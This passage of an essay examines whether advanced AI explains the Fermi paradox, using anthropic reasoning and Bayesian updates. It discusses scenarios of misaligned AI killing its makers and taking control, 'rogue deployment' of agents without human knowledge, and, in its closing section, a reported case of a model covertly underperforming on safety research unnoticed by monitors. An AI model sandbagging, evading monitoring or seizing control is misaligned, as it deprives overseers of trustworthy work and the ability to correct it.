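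Cook prefers to ask how much a decision matters in each possible world, which avoids choosing between SIA and SSA. On hypothesis A, one species faces humanity's choices and expands, while on B a million species face them and one expands. Someone who cares about the total good done, and who expects species in the same situation to choose alike, has as much at stake on either hypothesis. The million-to-one preference for B then makes no difference to plans about the far future.

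### Whether survivors underrate past dangers

Observer selection might also distort humanity's view of its own past, as in Rönn's story of the sealed rooms. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that people therefore underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that can destroy all observers. They call the histories that nobody could observe the anthropic shadow.

In their main example, each period has a 50 percent chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and humans have a 10 percent chance of surviving each eruption. Most of the lines that survive happened to have few eruptions. On average, survivors find an eruption in only one period in 11, so the true rate is 5.5 times what their records suggest. *A Pin and a Balloon* accepts the anthropic shadow and adds that some catastrophes may be overdue, so that surprisingly small human actions could set them off.

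Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that survival is evidence too. Suppose humanity has survived 11 periods with one eruption, and the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in 11. Given survival, a record of only one eruption is about four times as likely at the higher rate. But surviving all 11 periods is about 280 times as likely at the lower rate. Together, these favour the lower rate by about 72 to one. More generally, the evidence from survival cancels the bias from seeing only survivors' records, so a long record is about as reliable as a long series of coin tosses.

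Thomas imagines a Martian who was never in danger and studies the same record. The Martian should conclude that eruptions are rare. A human has the same evidence apart from knowing "I am human", and Thomas sees no reason why knowing this should change the estimate. *Against Anthropic Shadow* makes a similar point about a planet where a blue sky depends on the absence of past catastrophes. Once its inhabitants have read the historical record, they learn nothing more about the risk from the colour of the sky.

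In a universe with very many planets, some would have survivors at either eruption rate, so the choice between SIA and SSA matters again. SSA with a reference class of survivors does not depend on how many survivors there are, so it keeps the fourfold preference for the higher rate. SIA does, and it favours the lower rate by 72 to one. Someone who uses this narrow kind of SSA to escape Grace's argument should therefore accept an anthropic shadow. Using SIA avoids the shadow but means facing Grace's argument. Thomas would reject this choice, on the grounds that ordinary reasoning about chances should not depend on the number of observers.

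If Thomas is right, humanity's long past is good evidence that natural dangers are small. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 200,000 years. Surviving that long is a million times as likely if the yearly risk of extinction is one in 100 million as it is if the risk is seven in 100,000. The record for technological dangers is much shorter. The world has gone eighty years without a nuclear war that ended civilisation, but with 95 percent confidence that rules out only yearly risks above about 4 percent.

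## Whether advanced AI could explain the silence

A species can infer little about the danger of a technology it has just built from its long survival of natural dangers. Garrett (2024) suggests in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare* that AI is such a technology, and that it ends nearly all civilisations before they can settle a second planet.

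### How Garrett arrives at one or two civilisations

Garrett, a radio astronomer, assumes that other technical civilisations arise in the Milky Way and that they all develop AI early, which exposes them to two dangers. The first is that rival groups use AI in weapons and defence systems, which make decisions so quickly that a conflict could grow into an unintended nuclear war. The second is artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses its makers. It would no longer need them, might regard their use of energy and space as a nuisance, and could kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett doubts that merging with machines would save anyone, because a superintelligence would gain little from slow, fragile bodies that need constant upkeep.

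Living on several planets would help, because if AI killed everyone on one, people on the others might survive and learn from the disaster. Isolated outposts could also test dangerous systems before anyone used them at home. But AI is mostly a computing problem, while settlers have to deal with energy, materials and the harshness of space. Garrett thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades, whereas a self-sustaining settlement may take many decades or centuries. If AI outpaces settlement on every world, a civilisation stays detectable for only about 100 to 200 years.

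He puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation:

$$N = (R_* f_p n_e) \times (f_l f_i f_t) \times L \approx 0.1 \times 0.1 \times L = 0.01\,L$$

The result is one or two detectable civilisations in the Galaxy at any time. The first bracket covers stars and planets, and Garrett considers it fairly well established. The second is the chance that a suitable planet goes on to produce a technical civilisation. His value of one in ten is a guess that he calls highly optimistic, and he notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude lower. L comes from his scenario about AI and settlement, since nobody has data on how long civilisations last. Changing the two uncertain inputs changes the number of civilisations enormously:

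| Chance that a suitable planet produces a technical civilisation | L = 200 years | L = 10,000 years | L = 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.000002 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

In the bottom row, the Galaxy is almost certainly empty even if civilisations last a million years, so AI has nothing to explain.

The failure of radio searches is consistent with a short L, as Garrett points out, but it is also consistent with a long one. The ten years of searches that Margot described did not rule out about 6 million transmitters in the Galaxy, even if they all pointed at Earth the whole time. By Garrett's formula, that many transmitters would correspond to an L of 600 million years. Garrett says the searches reveal so little partly because large radio telescopes see only a tiny patch of sky at once, and he suggests that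 astronomers may need instruments that watch nearly the whole sky.

### The machines would remain

Garrett's formula gives the number of civilisations alive at one time, but far more would have lived and died. The formula implies that a new one appears every century, which at a steady rate makes 100 million over the Galaxy's 10 billion years. In Garrett's scenario, nearly all of them either destroyed themselves in a war or built a superintelligence that killed them.

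A superintelligence that outlives its makers is itself a technological civilisation, and it could be just as visible from afar as a civilisation of living creatures. If an AI kills its makers and then spreads to other stars, their planet has still produced a civilisation that could be detected. A misaligned AI that expands therefore can't explain the silence.

The journey would also be easier for machines, which need no air or water and can shut down for thousands of years on the way. Garrett accepts that a machine civilisation "would be especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread throughout the Galaxy. He then treats the absence of civilisations spanning many stars as further evidence of a filter that stops them within a few centuries. But this filter would have to stop the machines as well as their makers, and his account of superintelligence gives no reason why it would.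 Centauri Dreams' *Does Artificial Intelligence Explain the Fermi Question?* (2024) likewise argues that the limit of 100 to 200 years may apply to living civilisations, but searches should also reveal the activities of the machines that replace them.

The motive Garrett gives the AI makes this problem worse. The AI kills its makers because they use energy and space that it could put to better use. An AI that wants those resources enough to kill for them would presumably also want the much larger supply around other stars.

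A superintelligence would also be hard to escape by settling other planets. One reader of the Centauri Dreams article points out that if people can reach a colony, a superintelligence can get there first, since machines can withstand much greater acceleration. Garrett's remedy therefore works best against an AI that would not or could not leave its home planet.

AI and spaceflight are also linked. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, by the independent researcher Sergey Ivliev, describes a satellite that SpaceX unveiled in June 2026, designed to carry about 120 kilowatts of AI computing. The company has proposed up to a million of them. This may never happen, but if it does, AI will have a large industrial base in space before people have a settlement there. The machines would then be better placed than their makers to survive a disaster on Earth.

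If there have been 100 million civilisations, each one's chance of leaving expanding machines behind must be below about 7 in a billion to give even odds that none did. If biologists' lower estimates of the number of civilisations are right, that chance could be much higher and still give the same odds, but then the rarity of civilisations explains most of the silence.

The objection assumes that the machines have had time to become visible. In the loud-aliens model of Hanson and colleagues, expanding civilisations exist but their light has not reached Earth, and the model allows them to be AIs. AI could therefore kill its makers on most worlds and young species would still see an empty sky. But the silence would be due to the timing and distance of these civilisations, since an expanding civilisation that kept its makers alive would be equally hard to see.

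### Disasters that end both

The objection doesn't apply to Garrett's first danger, war, because the war comes before AI can manage without people. A nuclear war that destroyed the power stations and factories would destroy the AI too.

The war would have to leave no survivors who could rebuild, however. Hanson's point about disasters applies here, since a habitable planet may give survivors hundreds of millions of years to try again. Suppose that each attempt at advanced technology ends in war 90 percent of the time and in expansion 10 percent of the time, and that survivors rebuild after half of the wars. The chance x that the planet eventually produces an expanding civilisation satisfies

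$$x = 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5 \times x$$

which makes x about 18 percent, nearly twice the chance on a single attempt.

War would also have to come at the same stage almost everywhere, after AI is built into weapons but before a superintelligence or a settlement can survive alone. But species might develop technologies in different orders. On a small planet with weak gravity, spaceflight would be easier and might come well before AI. A species that already had a planetary government would have no rival armies to arm. Garrett thinks all technical civilisations will probably misjudge how profoundly AI will change them, because technology has never moved so fast. Centauri Dreams objects that this "probably" reflects a very human outlook, and human history is indeed the only example anyone has.

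A superintelligence might instead kill its makers and then die. This is most believable if the AI acts too soon. Designing a deadly virus may be easier than running an economy without workers, so an AI could wipe out its makers before machines can mine metals, make computer chips and repair power stations. It would then shut down when the electricity failed. But a capable AI would see the danger and have good reason to wait, so this explanation applies only to reckless AIs.

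AIs could also destroy one another in a war. This is most likely where no single AI or government is in charge, so it would support the final exam argument's claim that species without control of their evolution tend to end. Or an AI might cause a disaster with a physics experiment. If the experiment destroyed only its planet or star, any probe that had already left would survive. If the destruction spread at the speed of light without limit, it would have killed any observers it reached, so no such disaster can have happened anywhere in the sky we see.

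All these accounts require machines to fail before they launch anything that can rebuild itself elsewhere. Suppose an AI needs 100 years to do this after its makers die. For even odds that none of 100 million AIs lasts that long, each would need about a 17 percent chance of destroying itself every year. If it needs 1,000 years, the figure is about 2 percent a year. Either rate is possible, but the risk has to be this high on practically every world. Adding early wars to the explanation would still leave many AIs that have to fail. If war removed all but one in a million civilisations, 100 would still go on to build a superintelligence.

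### Machines with no wish to expand

The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio accept that machines probably outlive their makers. In Scientific American's *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, they argue that chemistry and metabolism limit the power of organic brains but not of computers. Machines might overtake humans in a century or two and then keep developing for billions of years. If the same happens elsewhere, living intelligence is a brief phase and most aliens are electronic. They would not need a planet with water and air, and might live in deep space.

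Such long-lived machines ought to make the silence more puzzling. Rees and Livio reply that natural selection favoured the fittest living things but will play no part in how machines develop, so machines may have no urge to conquer or spread, and might instead spend a billion years in quiet contemplation.

This shows at most that machines could stay quiet, but explaining the silence requires nearly all of them to do so. Rees and Livio also say that humans will be unable to understand alien machines' intentions, which makes it hard to be confident that the machines prefer contemplation. They even suggest that machines may like zero gravity because it suits building massive artefacts, and they recommend looking for Dyson spheres, which would make the machines that built them detectable.

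Natural selection would also probably continue, since it can work on software as well as genes. AI developers already produce many variants, reuse the designs and training methods that do well, and drop the rest. Competition between companies or armies can favour systems that none of them would have chosen if their rivals had held back. Even if this evolution favours cooperation, as Vallstrom argues, cooperative AIs could still decide to settle the Galaxy together.

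A single AI that had taken over its planet could stop competition there, but spreading to other stars might bring competition back. Messages between stars take years, and copies of the AI would have to adapt to different materials and sources of energy, so they would gradually diverge. Some would copy themselves faster than others, and selection would start again. An AI that wanted to prevent this would have a reason to stay at home. This is a better argument for quiet machines than Rees and Livio's, because it gives the machines a motive.

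But copies can learn different things and still keep the same goals. A copy could learn to use local metals while regularly checking its goals against several protected originals, using the kind of error correction described earlier. If that works well enough for an AI to keep control of its evolution for a billion years at home, it may also work in its colonies. An AI therefore has the most reason to stay at home if it doubts its own safeguards.

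*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* favours the scenario in which an AI forcibly restrains its makers because it considers open-ended expansion dangerous or wrong. Such an AI would have the same reason to limit its own expansion. If an AI killed its makers, that would not suggest it would limit its own expansion, since it might have killed them to get their resources.

### Gaining or losing control through successors

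Either a species or its successors can control evolution, so building AI can be a way to gain that control or to lose it. If the makers build AI that does what they intend, and use it to detect dangerous variants and stop them from spreading, they would have a guardian that doesn't age and can keep exact records of its purpose, which no human institution has had. Most methods that might preserve control for a billion years depend on such machines, so AI may be the only realistic way for many species to pass the final exam.

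A misaligned AI that takes over alone could use the same methods for its own goals. Its makers would lose control and perhaps their lives, while the AI would gain lasting control over which variants spread. If it then stayed at home, astronomers on other worlds could not distinguish it from a species that had built AI successfully, so the silence provides no evidence about which of the two is more common.

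If many AIs compete and neither they nor their makers can stop the competition, evolution would remain uncontrolled. It could also run much faster, because software can copy itself more quickly than people have children. The earlier argument about selection for expansion would fully apply to these machines, unless they destroyed themselves first. Of the three outcomes, this one is the hardest to reconcile with a silent sky.

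A species might also lose control without a war or a takeover. Ivliev discusses a 1988 chapter by Rudolf Albrecht, who regarded technology as a continuation of evolution. Albrecht argued that technological knowledge can outgrow what any individual understands or controls, and that people could become passengers in the systems they use to expand into space. Such a species might be healthy and content while machines made every important decision. It would still have control only if it could understand and overrule those decisions in practice.

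### Popov and Ivliev on rational machines

The astrophysicist Sergey Popov uses this gradual handover to explain the silence. Ivliev summarises his article, which appeared in the Russian newspaper *Troitsky Variant* in May 2026. Popov argues that as a civilisation becomes too complex for its members to manage, they delegate more strategic decisions to AI. If people want to conquer the Galaxy mainly for prestige or romance, a rational AI will have no reason to do it. Universe Today describes Popov's view similarly.

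Popov's proposal has an advantage over Garrett's because it doesn't require civilizations to die out or need a separate explanation for the machines' quiet. It also offers a common cause for the silence, since AIs on different worlds might all notice that a galactic empire takes a lot of resources and brings little in return, just as mathematicians on different worlds would find the same theorems.

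Rationality helps an agent choose good means to its goals but does not determine what those goals are. Ivliev objects that expansion could be rational for a civilisation that wants to preserve life and knowledge. He accepts that AI might reject crewed expeditions and giant monuments, but asks why it would refuse to make backups.

Backups could be cheap. Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light. Its kinetic energy is

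$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}mv^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 \times (3 \times 10^6)^2 \approx 4.5 \times 10^{13}\ \text{joules}$$

or about 12.5 gigawatt-hours. That equals all the sunlight falling on one square kilometre of collectors near Earth in about nine hours. The figure leaves out losses at launch and the cost of slowing down at the other end, but even a thousand times as much energy would be little for a civilisation with industry in space. A programme that launched one probe a year could send one to each of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years in 10,000 years. If each successful probe built two or three more from local materials, there would be between a million and a billion of them within a few million years.

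Ivliev calls the stage at which this becomes possible "autonomous AI-cosmoindustry". A civilisation reaches it when AI can design, build, repair and launch machines away from the home planet without regular help from living beings. The machines must process local materials and make at least some of their own critical parts, but they need not copy themselves completely. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years away from this.

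He expects the probes to be hard to see because they would be small and mostly dormant, send few messages, avoid living worlds and limit how many copies they make. Some might carry genomes or embryos. The best places to look for them would be the Moon, asteroids and stable orbits in the Solar System. Any signs at other stars would be faint, and large infrared surveys would miss them.

Yet Ivliev does not think hidden probes explain the silence. He concludes that old civilisations with autonomous space industry probably never arose close enough to reach the Solar System, because at least one would have sent probes and nobody has found any. He therefore places the filter before such industry develops, and he names the safe development of AI as one of the difficulties that might stop civilisations from reaching that stage.

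The two halves of this argument are in tension, because the harder the probes are to find, the less their apparent absence proves. People have barely searched the Solar System for them. If a probe here had only a 1 percent chance of being noticed by now, finding none would lower a 50 percent probability that one is here to 49.7 percent. A thorough search of the Moon and nearby asteroids would be a much better test, although it could not rule out probes elsewhere.

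The case for backups also leaves out a cost. Ivliev writes the condition for sending them as

$$pV > c$$

where p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy a civilisation confined to one place, V is the value of what the backups would save, and c is their cost. Since c is tiny and V is enormous, almost any risk of disaster seems to justify sending them. But probes that can build more probes might change, escape control and eventually threaten the civilisation that launched them. If r is the chance that this destroys what the backups were meant to save, and both risks are small, the condition becomes roughly

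$$(p-r)V > c$$

An AI that estimates that r is greater than p should stay at home, even if the probes take few resources to build. Ivliev proposes limiting copying and building in a way to shut each probe down, or sending probes that cannot copy themselves at all, which could bring r close to zero. Popov's quiet AIs would need a reason not to send even these probes.

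## What the silence says about humanity's chances with AI

AI may be a poor explanation of the silence, but a silent sky could still be bad news about humanity's future. Hanson put a number on the bad news in *Beware future filters*, a post from November 2010. None of the more than 10²⁰ stars that astronomers can see has ever produced a visible interstellar civilisation, so the Great Filter lets through at most about one star in 10²⁰. If a tenth of the filter, measured on a logarithmic scale, still lies ahead of humanity, that part alone amounts to a factor of

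$$(10^{20})^{0.1} = 10^{2}$$

and humanity's chance of becoming a loud civilisation is at most about 1 percent.

This figure depends heavily on how much of the filter lies ahead. If only a hundredth does, the chance of getting through is 63 percent, and if a fifth does, it is one in 10,000. The silence constrains the filter's total size but not the share that lies ahead. Hanson's view that most of the filter probably lies in the past therefore offers limited reassurance, since even if nine tenths of it does, the chance of getting through the rest is only 1 percent.

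A species can survive without expanding. The chance of becoming loud is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance that survivors expand. A 1 percent chance of becoming loud could mean a 2 percent chance of survival and then a 50 percent chance of expansion, or a 90 percent chance of survival and then about a 1 percent chance of expansion. Hanson allowed for both possibilities. A species with the second set of odds would usually survive, and might well pass the final exam.

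The 1 percent also covers all dangers combined. Hanson removed powerful hostile AI from a list of possible catastrophes because it would leave visible marks on the universe. That left engineered pandemics, nuclear war, sudden climate change, slow-spreading nanomachines, a totalitarian government that ended growth, and hostile aliens. Each seemed unlikely to him, so either the whole filter was in the past or some danger was much worse than it looked.

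### Updating a belief about AI

Bayes' rule shows how much the silence should change a belief about AI. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is nearly always fatal to the species that build it, and a 70 percent chance that intelligence is so rare that humanity would see nobody in any case. If intelligence is common, silence is certain if AI kills its makers without leaving a trace, but has only a 10 percent chance if AI is not usually fatal, perhaps because all the survivors stay quiet.

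The probability of silence is then 100 percent if the belief is true, and 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 73 percent if it is false. The new probability of the belief is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 1}{0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.73} \approx 0.26$$

so it rises from 20 percent to about 26.

Even this modest rise requires fatal AI that leaves no trace. If machines that killed their makers were as visible as surviving civilisations, silence would have a 73 percent chance either way and the belief would stay at 20 percent. If fatal AI had a 10 percent chance of leaving no trace and were otherwise as visible as survivors, the belief would rise to 20.6 percent. If fatal AI always became visible, the belief would fall to 19 percent.

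The probability of rarity matters more than anything else on the list:

| Chance that intelligence is rare | Belief if fatal AI leaves no trace | Belief if fatal AI is as visible as survivors |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 71% | 20% |
| 30% | 40% | 20% |
| 70% | 26% | 20% |
| 95% | 21% | 20% |

Someone who is sure that intelligence is common, and that fatal AI leaves no trace, should find the silence alarming. A discovery that intelligence is not rare would therefore matter much more, if the sky stayed silent, than the silence does now. It would raise the belief from 26 percent to 71 percent.

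The update changes humanity's own risk slightly less than it changes the probability that the belief is true. If AI has a 99 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth when the belief is true and a 10 percent chance when it is false, the update raises the overall risk from about 28 percent to 33 percent.

### How much depends on the starting assumptions

In the AI example, someone simply chose the starting probabilities. Verendel and Häggström (2017), in *Fermi's paradox, Extraterrestrial Life and the Future of Humanity*, tested how much such choices matter. They wanted to know whether Hanson and Bostrom were right that finding alien life would be bad news. Their model has three unknown chances: r, that a suitable planet develops simple life; s, that simple life leads to a civilisation like humanity's; and q, that such a civilisation becomes visible across the universe. With N planets, the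 chance of silence is

$$(1 - rsq)^N$$

Verendel and Häggström left out the fact that humans exist, because of observer selection, and tried three sets of starting assumptions. In the first, every value of r, s and q between 0 and 1 is equally likely. In the second, every power of ten is equally likely, down to 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The third is like the second except that r, s and q are all equal, on the idea that a universe may favour complexity at every stage or at none. With 10²² planets, the average value of q is:

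| Starting assumption | Before any evidence | After silence | After silence and a find of simple alien life |
|---|---|---|---|
| All values equally likely | 50% | 4% | 2% |
| All powers of ten equally likely | 0.43% | 0.42% | 0.35% |
| The same, with r, s and q equal | 0.43% | 2 in 10 billion | 2 in 100 million |

Under the first assumption, the silence is very bad news, and finding alien microbes would make it worse. Finding a civilisation at humanity's stage would be worse still, lowering the average q to about one in 10¹⁹. Under the second, the silence hardly matters, because r or s could easily be small enough to explain it. Under the third, finding microbes would be good news, because it would raise q about a hundredfold from the tiny value implied by the silence.

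Verendel and Häggström find the third assumption a bit too extreme, and they call all their conclusions highly tentative because there is too little evidence to outweigh the starting assumptions. The second assumption is also strange when applied to q, because it gives even odds that a civilisation's chance of success is below 10⁻⁵⁰ before anyone has looked at the sky. Ignorance about chemistry may justify such a wide range for the origin of life, but nothing people know about wars or machines justifies it for q. If the range for q is narrower than the range for the origin of life, the silence mostly lowers the estimate of r, as Sandberg and colleagues found.

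### What earlier civilisations may have tried

Miller and Felton (2017), in *The Fermi paradox, Bayes' rule, and existential risk management*, use Bayes' rule differently, to assess plans for survival. They argue that the cheaper and more promising a plan looks, the more likely earlier civilisations are to have tried it. If those civilisations did try it and the sky is still silent, the plan probably failed.

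Suppose people are 90 percent confident that a plan for safe AI is sound. Suppose also that a sound plan would lead to visible success half the time, and an unsound one never would. If ten earlier civilisations tried the plan and none is visible, confidence should fall from 90 percent to about 1 percent. But this assumes that the ten civilisations existed. If there is a 70 percent chance that nobody else ever existed to try the plan, confidence falls only to 86 percent.

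Miller and Felton recommend looking for advantages that earlier civilisations lacked. Turchin and Yampolskiy, in *"Cheating Death in Damascus" Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, quote their example of dark energy, which drives the accelerating expansion of the universe. If a civilisation like ours could not have detected dark energy a billion years ago, humans should try especially hard to find out whether it can help them. It is hard to see how dark energy would help with AI. Miller and Felton also suggest that astronomers look for planets destroyed by physics experiments.

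More surprisingly, they think the silence should make people slightly more willing to attempt a self-improving superintelligence, because a failed attempt might spread through the universe and be visible. Nobody has seen such a failure, so perhaps few civilisations have tried to escape other dangers this way. But an untried plan can still be a bad one, and its novelty would not make an AI any less capable of killing everyone on Earth.

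Miller (2018), in *When two existential risks are better than one*, argues that AIs which had killed their makers and spread should be visible, yet we see none. Strong evidence that AI is dangerous is therefore also evidence that few civilisations get far enough to build it, which puts the filter in the past. Miller concludes that humanity should possibly be more optimistic if it has convincing evidence of both dangers, AI and the filter, than if it has evidence of only one. This is a reason to worry less about an unknown disaster ahead, but it does not make AI any safer.

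### What a search of distant galaxies could add

In *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, Olson and Ord (2021) reach a gloomier result by using the self-indication assumption (SIA), as Grace did. In their model, a fraction q of civilisations at humanity's stage go on to expand between galaxies, all at the same speed v. Because the rate at which such civilisations arise is almost completely unknown, they treat every power of ten for this rate, over a very wide range, as equally likely.

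SIA here favours worlds where few civilisations expand, or where they expand slowly, because more empty space is left for species like humanity to arise in. The starting probabilities therefore change as follows, before rescaling so that they add up to one:

$$P(q) \to \frac{P(q)}{q}, \qquad P(v) \to \frac{P(v)}{v^3}$$

Someone who starts out thinking q is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent should end up thinking 1 percent is 50 times as likely as 50 percent. Their average estimate of q falls from about 25 percent to about 2 percent.

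A survey that finds no expanding civilisations doesn't change this result for q, because the model can account for an empty sky by making species like humanity rarer. The pessimism comes from SIA and from the fact that nobody had already occupied our part of space. The probabilities for q would return to where they started only if humanity began to expand between galaxies, but by then the danger would be over and knowing them could no longer help humanity get through it.

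Olson and Ord also argue that the result cannot be purely benign. If q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance that survivors expand, and the two are independent, SIA lowers both, but each only to the extent that people were unsure of it. Suppose the chance of survival is equally likely to be 50 or 90 percent, and the chance that survivors expand is equally likely to be 0.1 or 90 percent. The average chance of survival then falls from 70 percent to 64 percent, while the average chance of expansion falls from 45 percent to 0.2 percent. So someone who has no idea whether survivors would want to expand can accept the model and worry only a little more about extinction.

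Unlike most arguments of this kind, the model makes a prediction that engineers can test. Someone who initially gives equal odds to a top speed of 10 percent of light speed and one of 90 percent should become about 99.9 percent confident of the slower one. Olson and Ord expect Breakthrough Starshot, a project to send tiny craft at 20 percent of light speed, to run into frustrating difficulties. If much faster craft prove practical, that would also discredit the model's pessimistic conclusion about survival. The prediction weakens if existing surveys would already have detected some expanding civilisations. If they would have detected a tenth of them, confidence in the slower speed falls to 88 percent.

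Simulations could undo the result for q, as they could for Grace's argument. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* notes that SIA would then favour worlds where colonisation is common enough to fill a large share of space.

### Whether other species are a fair comparison

All these arguments treat humanity as one of a group of species with similar prospects. In *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, Bailey (2023) assumes that Earth is an average planet unless evidence shows otherwise. Life and intelligence should then be common, and the filter should lie ahead. Bailey thinks natural disasters are too rare to be the filter, citing an estimate that they give humanity less than a 1 in 14,000 chance of extinction each year. Climate change is slow enough for people to respond, and humanity has so far survived nuclear weapons. That leaves technologies that are harder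 to control, such as AI.

The first step of this argument does not account for observer selection. Humanity can be typical of species at its stage and still live on an extremely unusual planet.

No other species at humanity's stage is known, so there are no cases to compare. In a lecture summarised in *New Approaches on What the Fermi Paradox Means* (2020), Miller compared humanity to someone about to climb a mountain who believes that everyone who tried it before has died. A real climber could ask how many people had tried, but astronomers do not know whether any other species has made the attempt. Another possibility in the summary is that the climber, near the top, will realise that many people have crossed the mountain and built villages on the other side.

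Knowing that other species had died out would help humans estimate their own chances only if the circumstances were similar. A climber planning a summer ascent should worry less about ten deaths if they happened in winter. With AI, the outcome might depend on how many rivals are building it, how quickly it improves, and whether a planetary government already exists. Where humans can observe these things, their observations should count for much more than a guess about the average species. The average would matter most for a danger that gives no warning, since humans would have no better information about their own case.

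### Whether knowing about the filter helps

Humans know that a late filter may exist and could take extra care because of it. Carl Shulman, in *Future Filter Fatalism* (2012), doubts that this would be enough. He recalls a philosophers' story about a man who meets Death in Damascus and flees to Aleppo, where Death had planned to find him. If nearly all civilisations fail, nearly all their strategies for avoiding failure fail too. Adopting a strategy is therefore evidence that it does not work, unless very few other civilisations have adopted one as good.

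Simple arithmetic supports this. Let a be the average success rate, and f the share of species that have some advantage. Even if those species account for every success, their own success rate is at most

$$\frac{a}{f}$$

If 1 percent of species succeed and half of all species know about the filter, knowing about it can raise a species' chance of success to 2 percent at most. If only one species in 50 knows, the chance could rise to as much as 50 percent. But a species needs little more than astronomy and some curiosity about the empty sky to think of the filter, so others at humanity's stage could easily have done so. A rare accident of history would be a more promising advantage.

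This limit applies to whichever kind of success the average measures. Suppose 1 percent of species become loud and another 60 percent survive quietly. An advantage that half of all species share could then, in principle, guarantee survival. Rutt answers fatalism by pointing out that the Great Filter requires most civilisations to fail, but not all. That leaves a great deal of room for hope if survivors are usually quiet, but almost none if they are usually loud and there have been thousands of species.

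Shulman's argument also gives no reason to stop trying. He accepts that a strategy might improve humanity's chances even if failure remained almost certain, and doubling a 1 percent chance of survival would be well worth the effort.

Turchin and Yampolskiy suggest that if every sensible plan fails in the same way, a civilisation could instead toss coins to decide which technologies to develop. For a universe in which 100 civilisations have died, they propose about seven two-way choices, which give 128 combinations. The chance of survival would be about 1 percent at best, because a method that worked much better would have left visible survivors. They accept that random choices make sense only for people who are sure that a late filter explains the silence. With a 70 percent chance that the silence means intelligence is rare, humanity would be giving up its best plan in those cases for a 1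 percent chance of survival in the other 30 percent.

Vladimir Slepnev, commenting on a draft of their paper, compared the problem to an exam in which students must guess which fruit the examiner has in mind. A student who knows that an equally clever student has already failed should avoid the obvious answer, "apple", and need not guess at random. But some obvious precautions with AI, such as testing a system before using it, are obvious because they are useful.

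Another commenter, Paul Almond, proposed a policy of never becoming visible to other civilisations that have the same policy. If humanity adopted it, similar species probably would too, which would explain the silence even if none of them had died out. Adopting the policy would therefore give humans a reason to think a late filter less likely, though it would not protect them from an AI they had already built.

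### Direct evidence from 2026

Evidence about AI systems themselves can easily outweigh the silence. In the AI example, silence was at most about 1.4 times as likely if AI is nearly always fatal as if it is not. A test result twice as likely if AI is nearly always fatal would by itself raise that belief from 20 percent to 33 percent. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research without telling its users. According to the main result quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Astra completed about 10 percent of the hidden grading items when OpenAI framed coding tasks as safety research, and about 16 percent when it framed matching tasks as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed it. Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher,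 said there was no evidence of a deliberate strategy and suggested that the model treated the tasks as dubious but avoided refusing openly. The result is therefore weak evidence that AI will turn against its developers, but better evidence that developers can produce harmful behaviour without intending it or noticing it at once.

The same month METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Faster progress leaves less time to find and fix such problems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had already concluded that AI agents inside leading companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science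 at Anthropic, put the risk of human extinction within a decade above 10 percent while judging current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter in September. This is his personal judgement, which other experts may reasonably reject. Even if the silence applied to humanity's own fate as directly as to the belief in the AI example, it would raise a 10 percent risk to only about 13 percent if fatal AI never left a trace, and to 10.3 percent if fatal AI left no trace in just a tenth of cases.
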